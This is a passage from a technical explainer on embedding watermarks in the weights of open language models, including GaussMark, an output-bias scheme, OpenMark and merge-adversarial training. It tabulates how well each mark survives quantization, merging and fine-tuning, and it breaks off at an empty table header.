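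They measured how detectable the watermark was by the p-value, the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high. With δ = 2 and the previous token as context, the median 200-token text from the KL student had a p-value of 7 in a billion. The original watermark in the sampling software reached 4 in a billion billion, but either is strong evidence. Text quality fell, with perplexity rising from 11.8 for the unmarked model to 17.6 for the student. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger model. The sampling software's watermark alone raised it to 16.5, so most of the increase came from the boost and a little from distillation.

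The choice of context matters more to a student, which has to memorise the lists, than to sampling software, which can compute any list when it needs one. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so using one token as context means 32,000 lists, and using two means about a billion. With two, the median p-value was 0.1, which is hardly evidence of a watermark. Training five times longer lowered it to 0.012. A single list for every position is the easiest to learn, but it is also the easiest for outsiders to discover, because they could count which words the model overuses.

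An operator cannot remove a learned watermark by changing the sampling settings. When Gu and colleagues made the student always choose its most likely token, the watermark became easier to detect.

### A watermark can spread without the weights

The sampling method needs only the teacher's text, so outsiders can use it too. Gu and colleagues collected watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat and trained another model, Alpaca-7B, to imitate them. Llama 2-Chat gave no harmful answers to a set of toxic questions, while the trained Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to 71%. Those harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 when tested with Llama 2-Chat's watermark key. Gu and colleagues concluded that nobody should use a watermark to blame a specific model for a text.

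Gloaguen and colleagues consider such imitation a minor problem for open models, because anyone who has the weights can make the model itself write harmful text. It matters more for model attribution, since a match alone is not enough to tell whether a service copied the weights or only learned from the model's answers. These are different accusations, even though a licence could forbid both.

Distillation also works poorly on a model that has already specialised. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, tried three ways of distilling a watermark into a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for mathematics. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell almost to zero, and the watermark was barely detectable. One reason was a lack of data, since the correct watermarked solutions came to only 2.2% of the samples they thought the student needed. They got better results by distilling the watermark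 into the general model and copying the change across:

marked maths model = maths model + λ × (marked general model − general model)

The factor λ sets the strength. The resulting models kept nearly all of their specialised ability, and the detector reached an AUC of 0.92.

### GaussMark: a key made of noise

An owner can also write a text watermark into the weights without training. In *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025), the owner chooses one matrix in the model and draws a small random number for each of its weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The owner keeps these numbers as the key, adds them to the weights and releases the resulting model.

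The noise makes some texts slightly more likely and others slightly less. To look for its effect in a text, the owner goes back to the unmarked original and computes a gradient. For each weight in the chosen matrix, the gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability of the text would rise if that weight rose slightly. A marked model tends to write texts that the noise made more likely, so the gradient of such a text should point in roughly the same direction as the key. The test measures how well they agree:

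ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ × ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the key, g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is its length. The term ξ · g multiplies each number in the key by the matching number in the gradient and adds the results.

For example, suppose a matrix has just two weights, with a σ of 0.01, a key of (0.012, −0.005) and a gradient of (3, −4). The products of the corresponding entries add up to 0.036 + 0.020 = 0.056. The gradient's length is 5, so ψ = 0.056 / (0.01 × 5) = 1.12, which is too low to flag the text at an FPR of 5%. A real matrix has millions of weights, and small contributions from many of them can add up to a clear signal.

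GaussMark's main attraction is that the owner knows its FPR exactly. Normally distributed noise has the same spread in every direction. If a text is unrelated to the key, its gradient is a fixed direction, and ψ follows the standard normal distribution whoever wrote the text. A threshold of 1.645 therefore has a 5% chance of flagging an unrelated text, without the red-green test's assumption that tokens are independent. The guarantee covers one text and a randomly drawn key. Many answers from one unrelated model may have similar gradients, so if one is falsely flagged, others may be too.

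Block and colleagues describe detection as white-box, but the only weights it needs are the owner's own. The owner can therefore test a service from its answers, without access to its weights. The basic version of the test also requires the prompts, which the owner knows. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) states that the owner keeps the unmarked model as a reference. The owner would be wise not to publish it, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the key.

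The noise did little harm in Block and colleagues' tests. On school maths problems, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and rose slightly for two other models. But detection needs fairly long texts. At an FPR of 1%, Zhao and colleagues detected 71% of 200-token news texts from Llama 2 7B watermarked with GaussMark, and 58% from the same model with a distilled red-green watermark. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which trains the noisy model further to increase ψ, raised the detection rate to 98%.

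Block and colleagues designed GaussMark to recognise generated text, which they distinguish from marking the model itself. They tested whether the watermark survives edits to the text, but not whether it survives fine-tuning.

### The output-bias scheme

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the model's last layer. This layer can include a bias for each token, a fixed number added to the token's logit whatever the context. The owner shifts every bias by a secret random amount with standard deviation ε. A shift of +0.6 makes a token about 1.8 times as likely relative to a token with no shift, and a shift of −0.6 makes it about half as likely. In effect, this is a red-green watermark with one permanent list and a different boost for every token.

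To check a text, the owner adds up the secret shifts of the distinct tokens in it. The sum should be near zero for unrelated text and clearly positive for marked text. If the suspect model's weights are available, the owner can instead subtract the original biases from the suspect model's biases and compare the difference with the key.

Christ and colleagues prove that this mark is much harder to remove than to add. For a vocabulary of n tokens, adding it shifts the biases by a distance of about ε√n. Removing it requires a shift of about εn/√(log n), which is nearly √n times as large and would ruin the text. The proof assumes that the attacker does not know the original biases and can do no better than guess values near the marked ones. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only these biases.

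The experiments used two models from OPT, an older open family from Meta, and texts of about 300 tokens. At least 80% of the smaller model's texts were detectable once ε reached 0.5. With ε at 0.6 or more, over 80% of the larger model's texts were still detectable after an attacker added random noise as strong as the mark. Noise five times as strong hid the mark but reduced the quality score almost to zero.

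A real attacker could remove the watermark much more simply. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has a bias in its last layer, so the owner would have to add one. The operator would find an unfamiliar list of numbers in the model's files and could set them all to zero, which restores the unmarked model exactly. The proof doesn't protect against this because the operator knows the original model had no biases in that layer.

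### The ETH Zurich durability test

Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested these watermarks against common changes to open models. They marked Llama 2 7B in several ways, modified each version, and had each modified version continue the openings of 100 news texts for 200 tokens. They counted how many continuations the detector flagged at an FPR of 5%. The red-green watermark used γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and one token of context, and the model learned it through the KL loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also distilled KTH, a text watermark that ties each token to a position in a long secret sequence of random numbers.

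| Change to the model | Distilled red-green | Distilled KTH | GaussMark | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Pruning half the weights | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.91–0.97 | Not tested |
| Merge with 30% unmarked model | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Merge with 50% unmarked model | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
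| Merge with 70% unmarked model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| LoRA on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
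| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

An unmarked model would score about 0.05. With only 100 texts per entry, a figure near 0.50 could easily be off by ten points either way, so small differences between the columns mean little.

Quantization and pruning barely affected the watermarks. Both are designed to keep the model's outputs close to the original, and the watermark is part of those outputs.

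Merging was much more damaging. An equal merge with the unmarked model cut detection of the red-green mark to 0.50. This test is harsher than most real merges, since people usually combine models that all descend from the marked release. The output-bias scheme's strong results are partly due to a convention in SLERP, the merging method. Because the unmarked model has no bias layer, SLERP treats the two sides as perpendicular. An equal merge therefore keeps sin 45°, or 71%, of the secret shifts, while plain averaging would keep 50%.

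Full fine-tuning on web text defeated all four. Detection of the red-green mark fell from 0.99 to 0.35 in the first 500 steps, and to 0.22 after 2,500. Those first 500 steps covered about 8 million tokens, a twentieth of what Gu and colleagues used to teach the watermark in their KL runs, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was still climbing from zero.

If z-scores vary about as much between marked texts as between unmarked ones, a detection rate of 0.22 corresponds to an average z-score of about 0.9, or roughly five more green tokens than expected by chance in a 200-token text. The preference for green tokens is too weak to detect reliably in one answer, but it might be detectable across many.

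LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning. The detection rate for the red-green mark was 0.76 after 500 steps on web text and 0.52 after 2,500. Gloaguen and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. The secret numbers of GaussMark and the output-bias scheme are in other layers, so they did not change. Detection rates for both schemes still fell because the attention layers changed. The LoRA runs seem to have used the same low learning rate as full fine-tuning. Developers often choose a higher rate for LoRA, which might do more damage.

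Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to make the red-green mark more durable. They distilled it into the model, removed it by fine-tuning, and identified the weights that were further from their original values after distillation than after removal. Then they distilled the mark again, changing only those weights. Detection after an equal merge rose from 0.50 to 0.59, which could be chance, and after 2,500 steps on web text it was 0.22, the same as before.

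### Why the loss is greatest in the domain trained on

The mathematics rows in the table make the watermarks look more durable than they are, because Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned those models on maths problems but tested them on news texts. When they tested the same models on answers to maths questions, none of the watermarks survived.

Fine-tuning teaches the model to match the probabilities in the new data. That data was written without the key, so green tokens appear in it only as often as they would by chance. To predict it well, the model must stop favouring green tokens in that kind of text. In other kinds of text, the preference weakens only as a side effect. When the previous token alone determines the green list, the limited vocabulary of maths solutions probably also helps preserve the preference elsewhere. Training on them rarely affects which tokens the model favours after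 words and symbols they don't use.

Web text resembles the news texts in the test, and the model also learned the watermark while training on web text. Fine-tuning on it was therefore close to the worst case for the watermark among changes not meant to remove it.

Maths answers are predictable, so they would carry a weaker watermark even without fine-tuning. But Scharff and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on German text as well as on mathematics. At an FPR of 1%, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% in the domain of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% outside it. German prose is less predictable than maths answers, so predictability cannot be the whole explanation.

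This is a problem for a developer who hopes to recognise a model's text wherever it appears, because people mostly use a specialised model for its speciality. It is less serious for an owner testing a suspect service, who can choose the questions and ask a coding assistant for a travel story or a news summary. The operator could respond by making the assistant refuse anything other than code.

### Does longer distillation help?

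The watermark may fade so quickly because the model was trained on it only briefly. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked three versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For the first, they distilled the watermark into an existing GPT-2 using about 40 million tokens, although the step counts in the paper's appendix imply closer to 150 million. For the second, they distilled it into the same model using about 9 billion tokens. For the third, they started from random weights and trained on 9 billion tokens with the watermarked teacher from the beginning.

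They then fine-tuned each version and measured detection on 1,000 news texts, this time at the stricter FPR of 1%:

| Marked version of GPT-2 | Before fine-tuning | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Mathematics, 500 steps | Mathematics, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short distillation | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Long distillation | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
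| Watermarked from the start | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The longer training clearly helped. Starting from random weights helped further when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics, but not on web text. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model which has never learned from unmarked text has no unmarked behaviour to return to outside the new domain. The mathematics columns again show detection on news texts, so they do not show whether the model's maths answers kept the watermark.

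The gains probably would not carry over to larger models. Even with the short distillation, the watermark lasted far better in GPT-2 than in Llama 2. After 2,500 steps on web text, detection at an FPR of 5% was 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.22 for Llama 2. GPT-2's next-word predictions are less certain, so the boost probably changes more of its word choices and gives it a stronger initial signal than a larger model would have.

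More training also stops making the watermark more durable after a while. In a follow-up, Gloaguen and colleagues saved the marked GPT-2 at regular intervals and fine-tuned each saved copy. The watermark in the copy from 20,000 steps, or about 1.4 billion tokens, was more durable than in the version with the short distillation, and up to ten percentage points more durable than in the copies trained for longer. From 80,000 steps onward, the results hardly changed.

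## Training a watermark to survive later changes: OpenMark and merge-adversarial training

Longer distillation made the red-green watermark somewhat more durable but didn't prepare it for any particular change. Two later methods each target a specific change. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present OpenMark, which they first published as PRO and have since revised. It is meant to block the way fine-tuning erases a watermark. Scharff and colleagues' merge-adversarial training simulates merging while the model is trained to carry the watermark.

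### Why ordinary text erases the watermark

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama 3 8B on three kinds of text. The watermark's detectability collapsed after fine-tuning on ordinary text but held after fine-tuning on watermarked text. It fell sharply after fine-tuning on "anti-watermarked" text, which they generated by reversing the boost so that red tokens became more likely.

The kind of text used for fine-tuning determines how far the model's green share must move to match it. Suppose the green list would normally hold 25% of the probability, and the model has learned a boost of δ = 1, which raises the green share to about 48%. In ordinary text, about 25% of the tokens are green, so the gap is 23 percentage points. In watermarked text there is no gap. In anti-watermarked text, about 11% of the tokens are green, so the gap is 37 points.

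Xue and colleagues conclude that red tokens in the new data are the main cause of forgetting. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how much harm comes from changing the weights alone, because training on watermarked text also reinforces the watermark and could repair damage that has other causes.

If the diagnosis is right, the watermark should last much longer when someone fine-tunes the model on its own output, since that output also carries the watermark.

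### Letting the model help choose the rule

OpenMark has two parts. The first addresses the fact that a student learns the red-green rule imperfectly, which weakens the watermark even before anyone changes the model. When Xue and colleagues distilled a watermark with δ = 1 into Llama 3 8B, the detector still tested for the original rule, and its AUC fell from 0.99 on the teacher's text to 0.84 on the student's.

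OpenMark replaces the random green lists with a small neural network, called the policy, trained alongside the model. A frozen language encoder turns the previous ten words into numbers, and the policy uses them to give every token in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. The teacher is the unmarked model with these scores, multiplied by δ, added to its logits. Training adjusts the student to imitate the teacher, as in ordinary distillation, and also adjusts the policy to make the teacher easier to imitate.

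Without further constraints, the policy would learn to score every token zero, because the student could then match the teacher perfectly. That would leave no watermark, so Xue and colleagues add three penalties. The first applies when the scores in a context don't average about zero over the vocabulary, the second when a token is favoured across all contexts, and the third when scores shrink too close to zero.

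To check a text, the owner averages the policy's scores for the tokens in it. A high average suggests that the marked model wrote the text. The owner has to keep the policy private because it now serves as the key.

On the unchanged Llama 3 8B, this method detected 92% of 200-token texts at an FPR of 1%, compared with 83% for the distilled red-green watermark. Perplexity was 4.2, compared with 4.9 for the distilled watermark and 3.6 for the unmarked model. Some of the improvement comes from using a neural network, since a fixed neural policy that didn't adapt to the student reached 86% with a perplexity of 4.6.

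The red-green test has a formula for its error rate, but OpenMark's learned rule doesn't, so the owner has to set a threshold by scoring unmarked texts before accusing anyone. The threshold for an FPR of 1% worked well on similar material, flagging 1.28% of texts from the unmarked Llama and 0.82% from a Qwen model. It doesn't carry over to short answers. In a version for the smaller Granite-4.2-3B, a threshold set on 200-token texts flagged 8.2% of unmarked 50-token texts.

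### Making the watermark harder to erase

The second part of OpenMark uses this diagnosis. During training, Xue and colleagues construct an inverted teacher, which prefers the tokens that the policy disfavours. They call the student's distance from this teacher the anti-watermark loss. If later fine-tuning lowers this loss, the student is moving toward the inverted teacher and the watermark is weakening.

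They then compute which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest. This is their estimate of the direction of erasure. The student trains on the following objective:

L = L(imitation) + β × [L(anti) − L(anti, after one step of length α toward erasure)]

The first term trains the student to carry the watermark. The bracket measures how much damage one erasing step would do, and training penalizes that damage. For a short step, the damage is roughly α times the steepness of the anti-watermark loss, so the penalty pushes the student toward a region where that loss is fairly flat. Xue and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 5.

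This protection covers only small changes to the released weights, and a long fine-tuning run can move the model out of the flat region. Xue and colleagues' robustness proof has the same limit, and it also assumes that the training succeeds in making the loss flatter.

They checked whether real fine-tuning moves the weights in the estimated direction by computing the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. After 300 steps of mathematics fine-tuning, the cosine was 0.0048. This is small, but hundreds of times larger than the 0.00001 or so typical of two random directions among eight billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore contains a small but systematic push toward erasure, as the diagnosis predicts.

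### How much longer OpenMark lasts

Xue and colleagues compared OpenMark with the distilled red-green watermark and with the ETH Zurich team's attempt to store that watermark only in weights that fine-tuning had changed little. Each cell gives the TPR at an FPR of 5%, then at 1%:

| Change to Llama 3 8B | Red-green | Red-green in selected weights | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.92 |
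| Equal merge with unmarked model | 0.30 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.57 / 0.28 |
| Mathematics, 300 steps | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.43 |
| Mathematics, 1,500 steps | 0.23 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.17 |
| Code, 300 steps | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.43 |
| Code, 1,500 steps | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.12 | 0.39 / 0.17 |

OpenMark slows the loss of the watermark during fine-tuning but does not stop it. At an FPR of 5%, OpenMark took between 600 and 900 steps of mathematics fine-tuning to fall to the level that the red-green watermark reached after 300. The advantage was smaller on code, where OpenMark took roughly 400 to 450 steps to fall to the level that the other watermarks reached after 300.

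The erasure penalty's contribution is unclear. Adding it to the learned policy raised the AUC after an equal merge from 0.82 to 0.87, but stronger settings made the watermark less durable again. Xue and colleagues report this comparison only for merging, so OpenMark's lead after fine-tuning might come largely from having a stronger watermark to begin with.

More distillation had a larger effect. When Xue and colleagues increased the distillation data from 32 million to 160 million tokens, OpenMark's TPR after 1,500 steps of training on mathematics rose from 0.29 to 0.72 at an FPR of 5%. But perplexity also rose from 4.0 to 5.3, worse than the red-green watermark's 4.9 in the table, so the owner gets some of this durability by giving up text quality. Longer distillation also helped in the GPT-2 experiments.

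Because OpenMark's detector is learned, the signal might have survived in a form that the old detector could no longer detect. To test this, Xue and colleagues retrained the policy on the changed models. The TPR at an FPR of 1% rose only from 0.17 to 0.29 after the mathematics run and from 0.28 to 0.34 after the merge, so most of the signal was gone. An owner who suspects a paid service couldn't retrain the policy this way, because doing so requires the suspect model's weights.

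These results are probably optimistic, like the ETH Zurich team's mathematics results, because the test texts were continuations of web pages. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) show in *OpenStamp* how much the choice of test text can matter. They fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instructions, then tested them on both news texts and answers to instructions. At an FPR of 1%, the distilled red-green watermark was still detectable in 95% of the news texts but in only 9% of the answers.

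Bakshi and colleagues' own watermark, OpenStamp, did better on the answers, at 70%. It adds an offset to the model's last matrix, built so that the model's internal representation of the context selects among a set of green lists. The output-bias scheme also reached about 70%, but an operator can delete its added biases. OpenStamp's offset is harder to delete because it is mixed into a matrix that the model needs. When the team reset that matrix and retrained it on 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. The protection fails if the owner has ever published the original matrix, and further LoRA training on about 60 million tokens of web text weakened all the watermarks they tested.

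Even a low detection rate can be useful for model attribution. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* that an owner can combine the evidence from many answers. But if the answers were short and the true false positive rate were 8% instead of 1%, an unrelated model would produce about 40 flags in 500 answers instead of 5. The owner therefore needs to set the detection threshold using unmarked answers of the same length and kind.

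### Practising merges during training

Scharff and colleagues keep the red-green rule and change how the model learns it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The owner runs some text through the unmarked model and boosts the green tokens among the 100 most likely ones at each position. These are the target probabilities.
2. The owner draws a merge weight α at random between 0.1 and 1.
3. The owner forms a temporary merged model, α × marked model + (1 − α) × unmarked model.
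4. The owner measures the KL divergence between the target probabilities and those of the merged model.
5. The owner adjusts the marked model's weights to reduce this divergence, leaving the unmarked model as it is.

Ordinary distillation only requires the watermark to work in the marked model itself, but merge-adversarial training also requires it to work when a merge keeps as little as a tenth of the difference between the marked and unmarked models. In a similar method, MergePrint, Yamabe and colleagues trained a trigger pair through a practice merge with the base model. They used a fixed merge weight of 0.1, while Scharff and colleagues draw a new weight at every training step.

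In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, fixing the weight at 0.3 instead of drawing it at random lowered detection after an equal merge from 59.7% to 40.0% and raised perplexity from 6.25 to 9.35. A likely reason is that a watermark tuned for 30% strength is too strong in the released model. Random draws also include weights close to 1, which keeps the released model near its target.

Scharff and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in their main experiments. Before any merge, merge-adversarial training made the watermark no easier to detect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found it in 98.0% of English texts, compared with 98.7% after ordinary distillation. Perplexity on English was 5.69 with merge-adversarial training, 5.39 with ordinary distillation and 3.81 for the unmarked model, so most of the loss in quality comes from the watermark itself. Merge-adversarial training also took about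 three times as many GPU-hours as ordinary distillation.

With SLERP merging, it raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51. It also raised detection of KTH, the watermark based on a long secret sequence, from about 2% to 87% after an equal merge with the unmarked model. With the same settings, the gain was smaller for the red-green watermark in Qwen 2.5 3B, where detection after an equal merge rose from 27% to 45%.

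### Merging models that share a marked ancestor

Earlier tests mostly merged a marked model with its unmarked original, which the owner may never have released. People are more likely to fine-tune the marked release for different purposes and merge the results, or to merge a fine-tuned model back with the release to recover skills lost in fine-tuning.

Scharff and colleagues tested both of these, as well as longer chains in which a merged model is merged again. For the main case, they fine-tuned the marked release once on mathematics and once on German instructions, then merged the two in equal parts with SLERP. The table gives the percentage of texts detected at an FPR of 1%:

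| Model | English | German | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary distillation* | | | |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 34.9 | 41.4 | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuned on German | 35.4 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| Merge of the two | 34.8 | 21.6 | 8.3 |
| *Merge-adversarial training* | | | |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 36.1 | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Fine-tuned on German | 33.8 | 17.1 | 28.5 |
| Merge of the two | 47.0 | 70.4 | 53.0 |

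Merge-adversarial training barely helped against fine-tuning itself. With either kind of training, detection in the fine-tuning domain fell from about 98% to 15–25%. The German fine-tuning run that caused this drop was fairly ordinary in size, with about 58,000 examples and two passes, or roughly 1,800 steps.

More surprisingly, with merge-adversarial training, the watermark was easier to detect in the merged model than in either parent in all three domains. With ordinary distillation, the watermark did not recover this way after merging, and in mathematics it was weaker than in either parent.

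The arithmetic of averaging explains how a merge can restore a signal. Each parent consists of the marked release plus the changes from its own fine-tuning:

- mathematics model = marked release + changes A
- German model = marked release + changes B
- equal merge = marked release + ½ × changes A + ½ × changes B

The merge keeps the marked release at full strength but halves each set of fine-tuning changes, including the parts that had suppressed the watermark. SLERP gives nearly the same result as averaging when the models are very similar. The merge can't restore the whole watermark, because both fine-tuning runs pushed the model away from green tokens and those effects may add up. After ordinary distillation, the recovered part is probably too weak to detect. Merge-adversarial training makes the watermark detectable even at a fraction of its strength, so the same partial recovery is enough.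 Scharff and colleagues measured the recovery but did not test this explanation.

It would also explain why the training doesn't help against fine-tuning. A merge dilutes the watermark by a fixed proportion, whatever the watermark's strength. Fine-tuning keeps weakening the watermark for as long as the model favours green tokens more than the new data does, so it can remove even a watermark that resists dilution. Ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't contradict trigger pairs in this way, which may be why MergePrint's practice merges seemed to help against fine-tuning too.

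Merging with the unmarked original is still a useful quick test because it requires no fine-tuning. Scharff and colleagues compared it with chains of merges among marked relatives that contained the same share of the marked release. The merge with the unmarked original had the lower detection rate in 93% of comparisons, so the test usually underestimates the detection rate after such chains. The exceptions were in mathematics, when the mix contained a large share of the model fine-tuned on mathematics.

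The shortcut overestimates detection after TIES merging, which keeps the larger weight changes and doesn't simply average them. With ordinary distillation and an equal TIES merge, detection on English was 80% when the partner was the unmarked original, but only 32% in a chain of fine-tuned relatives.

### Longer training and reinforcement learning

These experiments are hard to extrapolate from, even for supervised training, because they used models with one to eight billion weights and mostly fairly short fine-tuning runs. In the mathematics run, OpenMark's TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 0.43 after 300 steps to 0.18 after 1,200, then levelled off, reaching 0.17 after 1,500. On Alpaca, it started higher, at 0.54, but was still falling steeply when it reached 0.17 at the end of the run. Someone who saw only the mathematics results might think the watermark had reached a stable level.

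The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. In Bakshi and colleagues' experiment, even an ordinary distilled watermark remained detectable in 95% of news texts after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The two teams used different models and training settings, and a larger learning rate or batch size could easily matter more than the choice between OpenMark and its rivals. Xue and colleagues accept that no watermark in the weights can survive unlimited modification, since a user can overwrite the weights completely.

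Reinforcement learning may damage the watermark less than supervised fine-tuning does. In its usual form, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A marked model's answers contain extra green tokens, so it learns from watermarked text rather than unmarked text. Training would consistently weaken the model's preference for green tokens only if answers with fewer of them tended to get higher rewards. That could happen if the watermark makes answers clumsier or less accurate, or if the reward includes a judgement of style.

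Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide some indirect support in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. As in Xue and colleagues' diagnosis, the text a model learns from seems to matter more than the training algorithm. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured abilities, and a watermark's faint preference among tokens might not behave the same way.

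*SLIM* (2026) tests this more directly, with a different kind of watermark based on specially prepared training sequences. Full fine-tuning and LoRA on 200,000 further sequences both weakened the signal, while reinforcement learning from human feedback had little effect. The experiment covered only three watermarked sequences, and it is weak evidence of how well a red-green preference would survive a much longer run.

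Reinforcement learning could also hide a watermark without removing the model's preference for green tokens. If training makes a model more certain of its next token, there are fewer positions where a green boost can change the choice. This would matter most for code and mathematics, which such training often targets. Many operators also fine-tune a model on human-written or third-party text before reinforcement learning, so even if reinforcement learning did no harm, it would start with whatever signal fine-tuning had left.

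## A watermark that appears only in answers to one kind of prompt

A red-green watermark trained into the weights normally appears in everything the model writes, but an owner who only wants to recognise copies doesn't need it everywhere. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues trained models to watermark their answers only in one secret domain, such as French (*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, 2025). The owner later asks a suspect service a thousand questions in French and tests all the answers together for the watermark.

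### Marking French and leaving the rest alone

As in ordinary watermark distillation, a student copy of the model learns from a fixed teacher copy. Each training step uses both French and non-French text, with a separate loss for each.

On French text, the student is trained with the usual KL loss to match the teacher's boosted probabilities. Gloaguen and colleagues used γ = 0.25, one token of context and a boost of δ = 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55. If green tokens hold 25% of the probability before the boost, they hold 95% after it, compared with 71% for the more usual δ = 2.

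On the other text, the student should behave exactly like the unmarked teacher. The loss adds up every increase in a token's probability:

L(other) = Σₜ Σᵥ max(pₜ(v) − p⁰ₜ(v), 0)

Here p⁰ₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at step t, and pₜ(v) is the student's. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, only the first probability rises, so the loss is 0.1. Counting only the increases is enough because probabilities add up to 1, so the total increase equals the total decrease.

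The French text came from the Lucie corpus. The other text was half Alpaca instructions and half web pages. Training took 2,500 steps on about 82 million tokens and cost about $6 in rented computing. Each of the two trigger-pair systems, Instructional Fingerprinting and Scalable Fingerprinting, cost less than a dollar.

Restricting the watermark to one domain also seems to make it more durable. Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked one copy of Qwen2.5-3B in French only and another in all its text, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca, Dolly or mathematics. Afterwards, the French-only copy's watermark was easier to detect on French prompts. This is probably because fine-tuning on unmarked English text teaches the all-text copy to drop its English watermark, which also weakens its French one, while the French-only copy has no English watermark to lose. But only a third of the all-text copy's distillation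 data was French, so its French watermark may have been weaker from the start.

### Pooling a thousand answers

To test a service, the owner sends 1,000 French prompts, cuts each answer off at 200 tokens and counts the green tokens across all the answers. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the watermark so that only 27% of the tokens are green, compared with 25% by chance.

In a single answer of 200 tokens, the expected number of green tokens is 50 and the answer has 54. The standard deviation is 6.12, so:

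z = (54 − 50) / 6.12 = 0.65

About a quarter of unmarked texts would score at least this high. In 1,000 such answers, or 200,000 tokens, the expected number is 50,000 and the answers have 54,000. If the tokens are independent, the standard deviation is √(200,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 194:

z = (54,000 − 50,000) / 194 = 20.7

The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the amount of text, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that amount. A thousand times as much text therefore gives a z-score about 32 times as high. Gloaguen and colleagues set the false positive rate at one in 1,000, which requires a z-score of about 3.1. The weakened watermark would reach that score, on average, after 23 answers.

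A watermark too weak to attribute a single text can therefore still be strong enough to attribute a model. In the earlier ETH Zurich durability test, the red-green watermark in Llama 2 faded to an average z-score of roughly 0.9 per text after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text. Over 1,000 independent texts, the same calculation gives a z-score of 28.

Real answers provide less evidence than this because common pairs such as "de la" recur and Gloaguen and colleagues count each distinct pair only once. If 50,000 distinct pairs remained and 27% of them were green, the z-score would be about 10, which is still very strong evidence.

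They also make a small correction for pairs that begin with the same token. A green list has a fixed size, so if one word that can follow "de" is green, the others are slightly less likely to be. This makes the count vary a little less than the usual formula predicts.

The false positive rate of one in 1,000 applies if the owner draws a new key for each test. In practice, the owner keeps the same key, and unrelated models use many of the same common word pairs. A key that happens to colour many of those pairs green could give several unmarked models high scores. The owner could check for this by testing some unmarked models with the real key.

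### The same fine-tuning for three kinds of mark

Gloaguen and colleagues compared the French watermark with the two trigger-pair systems on three models that had already been trained as assistants: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each marked model on Alpaca, Dolly, mathematics problems or French conversations, for roughly the same number of tokens each time. They then ran each ownership test five times. The table gives the share of the five runs that detected the mark, for the three models in that order:

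| Fine-tuning | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | French watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
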